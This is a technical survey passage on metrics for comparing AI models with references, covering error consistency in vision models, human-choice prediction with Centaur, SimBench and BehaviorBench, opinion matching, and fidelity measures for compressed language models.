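Model C agrees with the reference more often than B does, but its kappa is 0. It never makes an error, so its answers don't show which items are harder for it.

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two classifiers are equally accurate, a kappa between 0 and 1 equals the share of responses that one classifier would have to copy from the other while answering the rest independently. For example, a model that is as accurate as a person would get a kappa of 0.4 by copying that person's answers on 40% of the pictures.

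### Why a model better than people loses points

Suppose a model is more accurate than a person. Their agreement is highest if the model gets right everything the person does, plus some of the items the person gets wrong. They still disagree on those extra items, and the highest kappa the model can reach is

$$\kappa_{\max} = \frac{2p(1-m)}{p(1-m) + m(1-p)}$$

If the person's accuracy is 80%, a model that is also 80% accurate can score 1. A model's maximum score falls to 0.62 at 90% accuracy, 0.35 at 95%, and 0 at 100%. Models less accurate than people have a similar limit, because they must fail on some items that people get right.

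A low kappa can mean that the model differs from people in how many errors it makes, in which items it gets wrong, or both, and the score alone doesn't show which. Klein and colleagues recommend choosing images on which people are right about half the time, since kappa then equals the copied share whatever the model's accuracy. Even on such images, accuracy still limits the maximum kappa. With people at 50%, a model at 90% can't score above 0.2.

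### The model-vs-human benchmark

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) introduced model-vs-human, the standard benchmark of this kind. It has 17 sets of altered images. Five use a single alteration, such as reducing a photograph to a sketch or a black silhouette. The other twelve mostly apply a distortion, such as noise or reduced contrast, at several strengths. In a darkened laboratory, 90 people completed 85,120 trials. They saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then chose one of 16 categories such as chair, dog or airplane. People might do better with more time, but the short exposure and the burst of noise limit how far later brain areas can feed information back to earlier ones, which makes the comparison fairer to networks that process an image in a single pass.

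Researchers now usually report error consistency, accuracy on the altered images, and shape bias, which is how often a model classifies an object by its shape when shape and texture conflict. The original ranking used error consistency, the difference in accuracy, and raw agreement, but not shape bias. Researchers calculate error consistency between the model and each person separately, then average over people, distortion strengths, and image sets.

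Early tests found little agreement between networks and people. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues tested sixteen image networks and CORnet-S, which its developers had designed to do well on Brain-Score. On images with conflicting shape and texture, pairs of people had an average kappa of 0.33. CORnet-S scored 0.07 against people, about the same as an ordinary network called ResNet-50 and slightly lower than AlexNet, a 2012 network that scored 0.08. But CORnet-S and ResNet-50 scored 0.71 against each other. These networks evidently failed in similar ways to each other and differently from people, despite CORnet-S's good Brain-Score.

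A year later, the 52 models in the new benchmark included several trained on far more images, and the best of them were more accurate than people on most of the image sets. More accurate models also made more human-like errors on five sets where people were still more robust, including sketches and silhouettes, but not on the twelve where models were more accurate than people. The maximum on kappa probably explains part of this difference, because greater accuracy brings a model closer to human accuracy only until it matches people, and then widens the gap.

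Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, give more recent scores:

| System | Error consistency | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| ViT-22B, a very large image classifier | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| OpenCLIP, trained on images with captions | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

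Blurring the test images before giving them to OpenCLIP raises its error consistency with humans to 0.37, higher than any model had reached before. Even so, people's errors are more consistent with each other than with those of any of these models.

Wolff and colleagues also calculated that no system can exceed an error consistency of 0.674, and that a system would need an accuracy of 0.67, a little below the human average, to reach it. This maximum is well above the 0.43 for pairs of people because each person makes some idiosyncratic errors. A system that made only the common errors could agree with each person better than people agree with one another. As accuracy approaches 100%, the highest possible error consistency falls to zero, so no model can reach the maximum on both metrics. Averaging the two would reward a compromise that nobody has justified.

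### What shape bias measures

Researchers measure shape bias on 1,280 images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, such as a bear with a clock's texture. They discard every answer that matches neither object. Shape bias is the share of the remaining answers that match the shape.

Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often a model recognises either the shape or the texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a model that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same shape bias, 0.8, as one that identifies them in 80% and 20%. A model's shape bias can therefore rise because the model has become worse at recognising texture. Restricting the answers to a few categories also makes recognition look better than it is. Standard convolutional networks name the shape correctly in 20%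 of these images when researchers consider only the benchmark's categories, but in 4% when the networks can choose any label they know.

The human figure of 0.96 has problems too. When Kim and colleagues asked people to name either the shape or the texture, agreement between people was high for shapes (0.73 on a scale like kappa's) but low for textures (0.29). If people can't tell what the texture is, their answers will follow the shape whatever they prefer. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) adds that participants in the original experiment answered by clicking icons that showed each object's outline, which may have nudged them towards shape.

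Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time instead of putting two in conflict. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. They conclude that such networks depend on local shape rather than texture. But by their own measures, the two manipulations weren't equally strong. Smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. The comparison with people is sounder, because people saw the same shuffled images and kept 76% of their accuracy. A ResNet-50 with better training kept 62%.

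Shape bias is also close to its limit. Imagen's shape bias exceeds the human average, and *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports a network with a shape bias of 0.94, within the human range of 0.90 to 0.97, with some loss of accuracy. But Imagen's error consistency is 0.31, so a human-like shape bias guarantees little about a model's other errors.

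### Noise and difficulty

Until recently, researchers published error consistency without margins of error. Klein and colleagues estimated the margins by resampling the trials thousands of times and recalculating the scores. In the model-vs-human ranking of 52 models, every model's 95% interval overlapped with its neighbours'. The broad order was still fairly stable. The rank correlation between the original and resampled rankings averaged 0.88, so about 94% of pairs of models kept their order. People's lead over the models also remained after resampling.

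Brain-Score uses the same human data for part of its behavioural score. A network trained with CLIP's method came first in error consistency on that data, but any of the top ten could have been second. This uncertainty matters because behavioural scores dominated Brain-Score's overall ranking in 2024. With 400 trials, the interval around a single kappa is about 0.2 wide, which is roughly the gap between people and models. Klein and colleagues advise at least 1,000 trials per classifier, on images difficult enough to keep accuracy near 75%.

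Difficulty is hard to control, because a given amount of blur and a given amount of noise have no common scale. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, use human performance as the scale. For each of the 65 distorted conditions in the model-vs-human data, they computed

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_{\text{distorted}} - \bar{l}_{\text{clean}}}{s_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here l is the log-odds of a correct answer, averaged over participants, and s is its standard deviation across the undistorted conditions. A Δ of −3 means that the distortion lowered performance by three times the normal spread. The conditions fell into four groups, ranging from those that had almost no effect to those that degraded the images so much that people were guessing. Xu and colleagues left out this last group. Agreement is uninformative when everyone is guessing, but earlier averages had sometimes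 included such images.

Under moderate distortion, the errors of convolutional networks were more human-like than those of vision transformers, a newer design that relates all parts of an image to one another. Under severe distortion, the order reversed. Averaging over all distortions hides this reversal, and its cause isn't clear because the two model families differ in training as well as design. Models trained on both images and text did well at both levels of distortion, but none came close to agreeing with people as much as people agree with one another.

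Xu and colleagues also measured how often two classifiers choose the *same* wrong category, which error consistency ignores. If a person calls a blurred cat a dog and the model calls it a truck, error consistency counts this as agreement. The two measures differed clearly at low contrast, where people agreed closely on which images were too hard but seldom gave the same wrong answer.

### Odd-one-out judgments

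A model may correctly name a cat, a dog and a candelabra, so classification errors can't show whether it treats the cat as more like the dog than like the candelabra. To test this, researchers use the odd-one-out task, in which people see three objects and choose the one least like the others, implying that the remaining two are the most similar pair. Participants don't rate similarity, so differences in how they would use a rating scale don't affect the results.

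Martin Hebart and colleagues collected 1.46 million of these choices from 5,301 people, using pictures of 1,854 kinds of object from a collection called THINGS. That many objects form about a billion possible triplets, so the choices cover only a tiny fraction of them. To fill in the rest, researchers give each object a list of numbers and calculate a similarity S for every pair from these lists. The predicted probability that people will judge objects a and b to be the most similar pair among a, b and c is

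$$P(a,b) = \frac{e^{S_{ab}}}{e^{S_{ab}} + e^{S_{ac}} + e^{S_{bc}}}$$

If cat and dog have a similarity of 2 and each has a similarity of 0 to the candelabra, the predicted chance that people pick the candelabra as the odd one out is 79%. A fitting program adjusts the lists to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The fitted lists give a similarity for every pair of objects, including pairs nobody was asked about. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) uses one such method to produce a full table of human similarities, which researchers can compare with a model's by RSA. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) applies the same process to a network, using 20 million choices simulated from its internal activity, and compares the results with the human data.

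A simpler test needs no fitted space. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found which two of the three pictures produced the most similar internal activity in a network, and counted the third as the network's choice of odd one out. Guessing would match people's choices a third of the time. The highest achievable rate is about 67%, because people often disagree about triplets such as knife, table and candelabra.

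A network's accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs was almost unrelated to how closely it matched people's choices (a correlation of 0.10), and its size and architecture also had almost no effect. Its training data and objective mattered much more. Muttenthaler and colleagues then fitted a linear transformation that stretched and rotated each network's activity to agree with people's choices. The transformation improved the match on held-out pictures and on two other datasets in which people had arranged pictures by similarity. Much of the human structure was therefore already present in the networks, but they weighted it differently from people.

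Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, later retrained whole networks. They first fitted a "teacher" network to the THINGS choices, which it matched 61.7% of the time. They then sorted ImageNet photographs into clusters, used the teacher to label a very large number of new triplets, and trained other networks to reproduce those labels.

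To test these networks, the researchers collected new human choices at several levels of abstraction. Retraining helped most on triplets of broadly different things, where the original networks matched the majority human choice 36% to 57% of the time and the retrained ones 66% to 69%. The retrained networks exceeded the 62% agreement between people, which is possible because a majority choice is less noisy than one person's. The retrained networks were also more uncertain on triplets that took people longer to judge.

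The benefits extended to tasks with correct answers. The networks improved in 32 of 40 comparisons when they had to learn a new category from a single labelled picture. Their accuracy on a set of photographs chosen to fool image networks rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. These results are better than those Rahbar got by training language models on brain recordings, probably in part because a million choices contain far more usable information than noisy responses to 627 sentences. But some of the benefit may not depend on human judgments. A network would learn from the clusters alone that lizards belong with other animals and not with plants of a similar colour, and it could perhaps learn the same from an ordinary list of categories.

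### Gestalt grouping

In August 2026, Athreya and Malladi (2026) combined the two kinds of test in *More Accurate, Less Human*. They tested 45 newer models, ranging from image networks to commercial systems such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The four tasks were drawn from Gestalt psychology, which studies how people organise what they see into wholes. The models had to name objects from black silhouettes, pick the odd one out of three colours, pick the odd one out of three THINGS objects, and count the differently coloured groups of points in a chart.

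Silhouettes were the only task with both correct answers and a record of individual people's errors. Ten people had averaged 72% accuracy, and their error consistency, measured as the mean kappa between pairs of them, was 0.489. Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than people, but only four of those reached the human level of error consistency. The table shows five of the models, and its last two columns give the share of triplets on which each model matched people's choice.

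| System | Silhouette accuracy | Silhouette kappa | Odd colour | Odd object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.719 | 0.489 | | 0.863 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.775 | 0.589 | 0.542 | 0.404 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.851 | 0.493 | 0.767 | 0.538 |
| CLIP | 0.750 | 0.453 | 0.508 | 0.498 |
| SigLIP | 0.838 | 0.365 | 0.517 | 0.456 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.825 | 0.319 | 0.708 | 0.488 |

Greater accuracy lowers the highest kappa a model can reach, but not by enough to explain these results. When compared with one person who is 72% accurate, a model that is 84% accurate could still score about 0.66, far above SigLIP's 0.365. GPT-5.4 Pro was more accurate than SigLIP, and its errors were also more human-like.

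The scores of individual models are less certain, because the silhouette test had only 80 images. Four models reached the human level of consistency, and for all of them except GPT-5.4 Pro, the margin of error for accuracy included the human average. The test may also favour models. In the 2021 benchmark, silhouettes were among the five image sets on which more accurate models made more human-like errors. That may be why a few models matched people here when none came close in the study by Xu and colleagues, which tested older models, mostly on graded distortions.

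A model's human-like score on one task also did little to predict its scores on the others. Claude Opus 4.6 had the most human-like errors on silhouettes, but it matched people's choice of the odd object only 40% of the time. A model that always picked the first object would have scored 39%. Across the four tasks, the correlations between model rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.62. People can distinguish at most somewhere between 6 and 12 colour groups at once, but the models' accuracy on the chart task did not change consistently around that limit.

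## Human answers and decisions as the reference for language models

Error consistency only works when answers are right or wrong. Many questions that researchers ask people have no correct answer, such as which of two gambles to take or whether a government should raise taxes. Benchmarks for language models therefore compare the model's answers directly with people's. Some measure how well the model predicts each person's choice, and others measure how closely the distribution of its answers matches a population's.

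### Scoring individual choices and whole populations

A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, so researchers can look up the probability it gave to the option a person went on to choose. The usual score is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), averaged over T choices:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t(\text{the person's choice})$$

Lower scores are better. A model that always gives the correct choice a probability of 1 scores 0, and one that always gives each of two options a probability of 0.5 scores ln 2, or about 0.69.

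The other kind of score ignores who chose what. If P(k) is the share of people who chose option k and Q(k) is the model's probability for it, the total variation distance is

$$\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |P(k)-Q(k)|$$

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, rescale it against U, an even spread over the options:

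$$S = 100\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

A perfect match scores 100 and an even guess scores 0. (In practice they average the denominator over a whole dataset, because it is zero when people split evenly.)

Suppose 70% of a population chooses A and 30% chooses B. Three models give everyone the same forecast:

| Probability the model gives to A | People whose choice it guesses | NLL | TVD | S |
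|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 70% | 1.39 | 0.29 | −45 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.61 | 0 | 100 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0 |

The first model almost always answers A. Without information about individuals, no model could guess more people's choices correctly. But the model describes the population less accurately than a 50/50 split would, because it leaves out nearly everyone who chose B. The NLL also penalizes this error, since the model gave B a probability of only 1%, but a benchmark that counted correct guesses would not.

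The second model matches the population's distribution of answers perfectly but makes the same prediction for every person. If people's earlier answers reveal who will choose B, a model that uses them could lower the NLL from 0.61 towards 0. The distribution score could not improve, because it is already 100.

### How Centaur learned to predict choices

The best-known attempt to predict individual choices is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on their Psych-101 dataset, which contains 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Many of the experiments are "bandit" tasks, in which people choose repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts. Others test memory, categorisation or planning.

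The researchers rewrote every experiment by hand as text. Each transcript covers one participant's whole session, with the instructions followed by every stimulus, choice and outcome in order. To train Centaur, they added parameters equal to 0.15% of the original model's and trained only those. They counted only the errors on the words that recorded a person's choice, so Centaur learned to predict what people did rather than to complete the instructions.

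For the main test, Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and used it to predict the choices of the rest. They compared it with the original Llama and with 14 cognitive and statistical models, most of which psychologists had designed for particular kinds of task. They then tested Centaur on experiments that were not in the training data. The table gives the NLL for each test.

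| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Bandit task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | |

Centaur's negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 0.44 means it typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur beat the cognitive model in all but one experiment. The new cover story replaced spaceships with magic carpets, and the three-option bandit extended a two-option task in the training data.

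The result for logical reasoning is weaker than it looks. The questions came from the Law School Admission Test, which normally offers five answers per question. If the experiment kept all five, giving each answer equal probability would score ln 5, or 1.61, slightly better than Centaur.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the cognitive models. Binz and colleagues fitted each one with a single set of parameters for all the training participants, while psychologists usually fit a separate set to each person, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) note in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. Centaur reads each participant's earlier choices, so it can adapt to that person's habits in ways that a cognitive model with shared parameters cannot. For the three-option bandit, the cognitive model also had to use parameters fitted to the two-option task.

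### Predicting the next choice and producing a whole session

In all of these tests, Centaur's input included the person's real choices up to the one it had to predict. A simulated participant instead has to continue from its own earlier choices and their outcomes.

A model can predict a person's choices accurately and still behave differently from that person when it plays by itself. Suppose a person chooses the left machine 55 times, notices that the right one has become better, and chooses it for the remaining 45 trials. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right on 98 of the 99 trials after the first, but it would never switch machines if it played by itself.

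Binz and colleagues did run some simulations of this kind. In the horizon task, people choose between two slot machines and know how many choices they have left. Centaur averaged 54.1 points, close to people's 52.8, and explored uncertain options about as much as they did. In another task, its simulated players showed the same mixture of learning strategies as a human population.

Namazova and colleagues tested whether Centaur reproduces two effects seen in people on the horizon task. People with six free choices explore more than people with one, because they have time to use what they learn, and their choices improve over the remaining trials. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model did, but it reproduced neither effect when it played by itself. The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. The task was designed to study the sequence of choices, and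 a simulated group can earn a human-like average through a different sequence.

A second test used two slot machines whose chances of paying out, 80% and 20%, swapped after 50 trials. Centaur predicted choices better than Llama but adapted less to the swap when it played by itself. In some runs it kept choosing the machine that now paid out less often. The choices it had to predict came from a standard learning model, not from people, so the test is better evidence that a model can predict choices well but simulate them poorly than that Centaur behaves unlike people.

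The third test was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which is not in Psych-101. Participants sort cards by colour, shape or number without being told which rule applies, and the rule changes without warning. A specialised model beat Centaur at both prediction and simulation. Centaur kept using old rules, and abandoned correct ones, far more often than people did. So Centaur's success on the new tasks that Binz and colleagues chose doesn't guarantee success on others.

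### Whether Centaur uses the task

Centaur could also predict well by following patterns in the choices themselves, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where its advantage was largest. They changed the transcripts in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the stimuli, choices and outcomes.
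- They replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time, whatever else the text contained.
- They removed everything except the sequence of choices.

Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks with either of the first two changes, and on two of the tasks when given only the sequence of choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

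The last condition is the strongest evidence for this, because a bare list of key presses leaves out the task entirely, while the cognitive models that Centaur beat were given the full task. In the condition without instructions, Centaur could still infer much of the task from the outcomes, which in one experiment included how many points the other choice would have earned. The instruction to answer J is also an odd test for a model trained to predict people, because if the transcript shows a participant pressing other keys, the best prediction is that the participant will continue to ignore the instruction.

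Centaur predicted best with the original transcript in every comparison, so it did use the rest of the text to some extent. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports the opposite test: when researchers removed the history of choices and left the task, Centaur did worse than specialised models on some tasks. Much of its lead therefore seems to come from regularities in people's sequences of choices. Those regularities are real human behaviour, and cognitive models that omit them are incomplete, but knowing them tells us little about how people solve a particular task.

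For its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Live Science asked Binz and colleagues about Liu and Ding's results but had received no response by publication. The article also quotes Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who was not involved in either study. Burr thinks a test on four tasks doesn't refute the broader programme but does "shift the burden of proof".

### Behaviour without cognition

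Other critics argue that Centaur would not be a theory of the mind even if it predicted behaviour perfectly. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) call it a step towards a model of behaviour "sans cognition". They point out that any serious theory of memory rules out certain patterns, such as people remembering long lists better than short ones, or recalling events more easily as time passes. The method behind Centaur could fit data with either pattern, so its success with real data doesn't explain why people don't show them.

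Orr and colleagues ask what the method that trained Centaur on human data could have learned from other data. A result from Binz and colleagues doesn't answer this, because it concerns Centaur after that training. In a game that involved predicting other players, Centaur predicted human players correctly 64% of the time and an artificial player only 35% of the time, much as people had.

Their more practical objection is that people and Centaur did different experiments. People saw pictures and responded under time pressure, while Centaur read a transcript. Nobody has given the text versions to people, so some differences between Centaur and people may come from the format. The format matters a lot for a test of quick reactions, but probably very little for a choice between gambles described in words.

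Centaur also lacks some basic human limits. *Centaur: A model without a theory*, by Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, reports "wildly implausible behaviour" under simple experimental changes and absurd instructions. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, the team found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. O'Grady (2025), in a Science news story, mentions critics who found that Centaur could recall more digits than people can and respond at superhuman speed.

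A case study in the original paper is the best reply to the charge that Centaur explains nothing. People had chosen between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. Binz and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a description of people's strategy. According to this description, people pick the product with more good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers turned this into a formal model, then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the new model did not. In these cases, people had followed a more reliable expert against the majority. The researchers then replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, which gave them a model that fitted as well as Centaur and that people can understand.

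Centaur helped here by identifying which choices were predictable, which it could do without working like a mind. The explanation comes from the simpler model. Binz and colleagues describe turning Centaur into a unified theory of cognition as the next step.

A good fit also does not seem to require Centaur's special training. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose language models access to a description of one of Centaur's main test tasks. These models fit people's choices almost as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant.

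### SimBench

SimBench tests whether a model can predict how a whole group will answer. Hu and colleagues combined 20 existing datasets of multiple-choice questions, including opinion surveys, personality questionnaires, risky gambles and moral dilemmas. The participants came from more than 130 countries. One part has 7,167 questions about the datasets' general populations, and the other has 6,343 about narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49.

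The researchers tested 45 models available by early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8, meaning it removed about 41% of the error that an even guess would make. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 followed, both at about 34.5. Ten models scored below zero.

Larger models did better. Within a model family, each doubling of the number of parameters raised the score by roughly the same amount. Letting a model reason at length before answering made almost no difference. Hu and colleagues suspect that deliberation makes the answers too rational, since people often rely on quick rules of thumb.

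Hu and colleagues compared 13 raw language models with their instruction-tuned versions, which are trained to act as assistants. They measured how much people disagreed on each question by entropy, scaled so that 0 means everyone gives the same answer and 1 means an even split. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and became a loss above an entropy of about 0.8, which for two options is roughly a 76–24 split.

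This fits the two-option example. Instruction tuning rewards a single good answer, so it pushes probability onto one option. That is harmless when nearly everyone chooses that option, but it makes the model less similar to people when 30% of them choose the other. However, Hu and colleagues took the raw models' probabilities directly but asked the tuned models to write out percentages. They found that each method suited its type of model, but some of the difference between the models may still come from the method.

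Centaur scored 8.5, about half the score of the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama of the same size (16.6). Both improved on the raw Llama, but Centaur kept the raw model's wide spread of answers, while the tuned model did better where people agreed.

Scores also varied by topic. Models predicted people's stated opinions better than their choices between gambles or in moral dilemmas. On questionnaires about manipulativeness and conspiracy beliefs, even the leading models often did worse than a guess that treated every answer as equally likely, perhaps because assistant training discourages such answers.

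### BehaviorBench

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) scores models separately on individuals and on populations. Its 12 tasks draw mainly on records of economic games and answers to a personality questionnaire. In one task, a model has to predict one of a person's questionnaire answers from all the others.

For populations, they use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predicted answers would have to move along the scale to match people's. Suppose everyone answers 5 on a five-point scale. Predicting 4 for everyone gives a distance of 1, and predicting 1 for everyone gives a distance of 4. The total variation distance would be 1 in both cases, because neither prediction overlaps with the real answers.

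Each model's overall result is the average share of the other models that it beats on a task. Among 20 models, the leaders were Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Model | Rank on individuals | Rank on populations | Spread of answers relative to people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 3 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 9 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 | 11 | 0.63 |
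| Centaur | 18 | 2 | 0.93 |

The last column shows the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of people's answers. General-purpose models' answers varied too little, even when their average was about right. Centaur's answers had nearly the right spread, but it often assigned them to the wrong people.

Three of the 11 tasks in the individual ranking score the model on winning a game, predicting the content of research papers, and answering questions from an economics contest, rather than on similarity to participants. These tasks favour strong general-purpose models, but they don't account for Centaur's low rank, because it beat at most five of the 19 other models on seven of the remaining eight tasks.

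Even the best models were far from the limit. Given all of a person's other questionnaire answers, the best model predicted the missing one 49% of the time. For populations, Huang and colleagues estimated a noise ceiling by comparing people with resampled groups of the same people. The smallest distance on each task was on average 4.6 times that value.

Training on behavioural data helped more with populations than with individuals. Huang and colleagues trained two models on about 650,000 examples from the same kinds of sources as the benchmark. Performance on populations improved by 46% to 63%, and performance on individuals improved by 4% to 12%. A model can learn the pattern in a population's answers once, but predicting individuals also requires information that may not be in the prompt.

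Results on one benchmark don't carry over reliably to another. In *ODYSSIM*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to imitate people in conversations, role-play and experiments. It came first or tied for first on eight of their own 23 tasks, more than any of the much larger commercial models they tested. But on BehaviorBench, it did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro on 18 of 20 measures.

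### Matching opinions, and whose

Opinion-matching benchmarks apply distribution scores to survey questions. Two of the best known are OpinionQA, which uses surveys of Americans, and GlobalOpinionQA, which covers many countries. In SimBench, which includes both datasets, the model is given a group and must predict that group's answers. Researchers can instead ask for the model's own opinions and see whose answers they resemble.

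A model's score depends on which population's answers serve as the reference. Suppose 60% of a country supports a policy, including 80% of city residents and 30% of rural residents. If one model predicts 75% support and another predicts 45%, both are 15 points from the national figure, but the first is closer to city residents and the second is closer to rural residents.

| Reference population | Distance of the first model | Distance of the second model |
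|---|---|---|
| Whole country | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| City residents | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Rural residents | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The two models score equally against the opinions of the whole country, but the first scores much higher against those of city residents, and the second against those of rural residents. None of these rankings is correct in general. A benchmark that reports only "similarity to human opinion" doesn't show which group's opinions it used.

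Models that can adjust to a named group should avoid some of this, but they adjust imperfectly. When Hu and colleagues asked for a specific group's answers instead of the general population's, scores fell by an average of 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious people are, 5.0 for political groups and 1.2 for men and women. They had picked questions on which groups differ, so the drop would usually be smaller on other questions.

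The drop also varied by model. GPT-4.1 lost 3.9 points and DeepSeek-V3 lost 1.3. That 2.6-point difference is larger than the 1.7 points between them in the overall ranking, so changing the population could reverse their order.

The reference also depends on who was sampled. Only eight of SimBench's 20 datasets used representative sampling, and one of the groups it calls a general population is American workers on an online job site. All the questions are in English, including those from surveys in Africa and Latin America. Psych-101 has a similar limitation, since most of its participants come from rich Western countries. Matching any of these groups shows that a model can predict the group's opinions, but not that it shares the group's values.

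### When simulated participants count as evidence

Binz and colleagues suggest using Centaur to plan experiments, for instance to find the design with the largest effect or to work out how many participants a study needs. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for this kind of work that turns a published study into a program language models can take part in. Twelve social scientists who tried it thought it useful for understanding published procedures and testing new ones, but stressed that the results can't replace evidence from people.

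Liu, Shang and colleagues require researchers to show that simulated participants match people when the claim is about people, but not when it is about how AI systems behave. The match also has to hold for the particular setup, because simulated answers change with the model, the description of the participant, the wording of the prompt and the order of the options. Their tool lets researchers vary these settings while keeping the study fixed, to see whether a finding depends on them.

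The experiments on Centaur suggest that researchers who want to simulate whole sessions also need to test whole sessions, including whether they show the effect the task was designed to measure. Liu and Ding recommend testing with unusual inputs, because a model that has learned a shortcut can do well on any test that resembles its training data.

To plan a study, a researcher needs to know how much people's answers vary as well as their average. The number of participants needed to detect an effect of a given size grows with the square of the standard deviation. In the general-purpose models that Huang and colleagues examined most closely, the standard deviation of answers was between 0.53 and 0.70 times the human value. A researcher who relied on one of these models would recruit only about 28% to 49% of the people required, even if the model predicted the size of the effect exactly.

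## Another model as the reference

Engineers often build one AI model to reproduce another. In distillation, they train a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually larger. In compression, they store a finished model with fewer or less precise numbers. The most common form is quantization, which rounds the model's weights, typically from 16 bits each to 8 or 4. Pruning sets some weights to zero, and other methods remove whole layers.

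The natural reference for a compressed model is the original. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) argue in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that compression aims to produce a cheaper model that can replace the original with little effect on users, and that developers should therefore measure how much the compressed model differs from the original as well as how many questions it gets right.

A model is also a far more convenient reference than a brain or a group of people. Researchers can give it any number of inputs and read the probability it assigns to every possible next token. A quantized copy has the same vocabulary, so they can compare its probabilities with the original's token by token. These measurements have hardly any noise, so the ceiling is close to a perfect match. Sampled text is noisier because a model's answers to the same prompt vary between samples.

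### Measures of fidelity

Top-1 agreement is the share of inputs for which two models give their highest probability to the same output. For compressed language models, Dutta and colleagues define flips as the share of questions on which the answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right after compression. If compression turns 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right on a 1,000-question test, accuracy is unchanged but flips are 10%.

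The proportion of flips is one minus the observed agreement used in error consistency. In this example, the two models are both right or both wrong on 90% of questions. If each is 70% accurate, their error consistency is 0.76. Flips don't include changes from one wrong answer to another. Counting those changes would have raised the figures of Dutta and colleagues by another 20% to 40% on multiple-choice tests.

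The other two measures use the full probabilities. Write P(v) for the original's probability for token v and Q(v) for the copy's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_v P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

and its unit is the nat. Total variation, the same distance that SimBench applies to survey answers, is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The table shows two changes to a choice between three tokens.

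| Original | Copy | Total variation | KL | Most likely token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.42, 0.48, 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.014 | Changes |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.82, 0.13, 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.036 | Stays the same |

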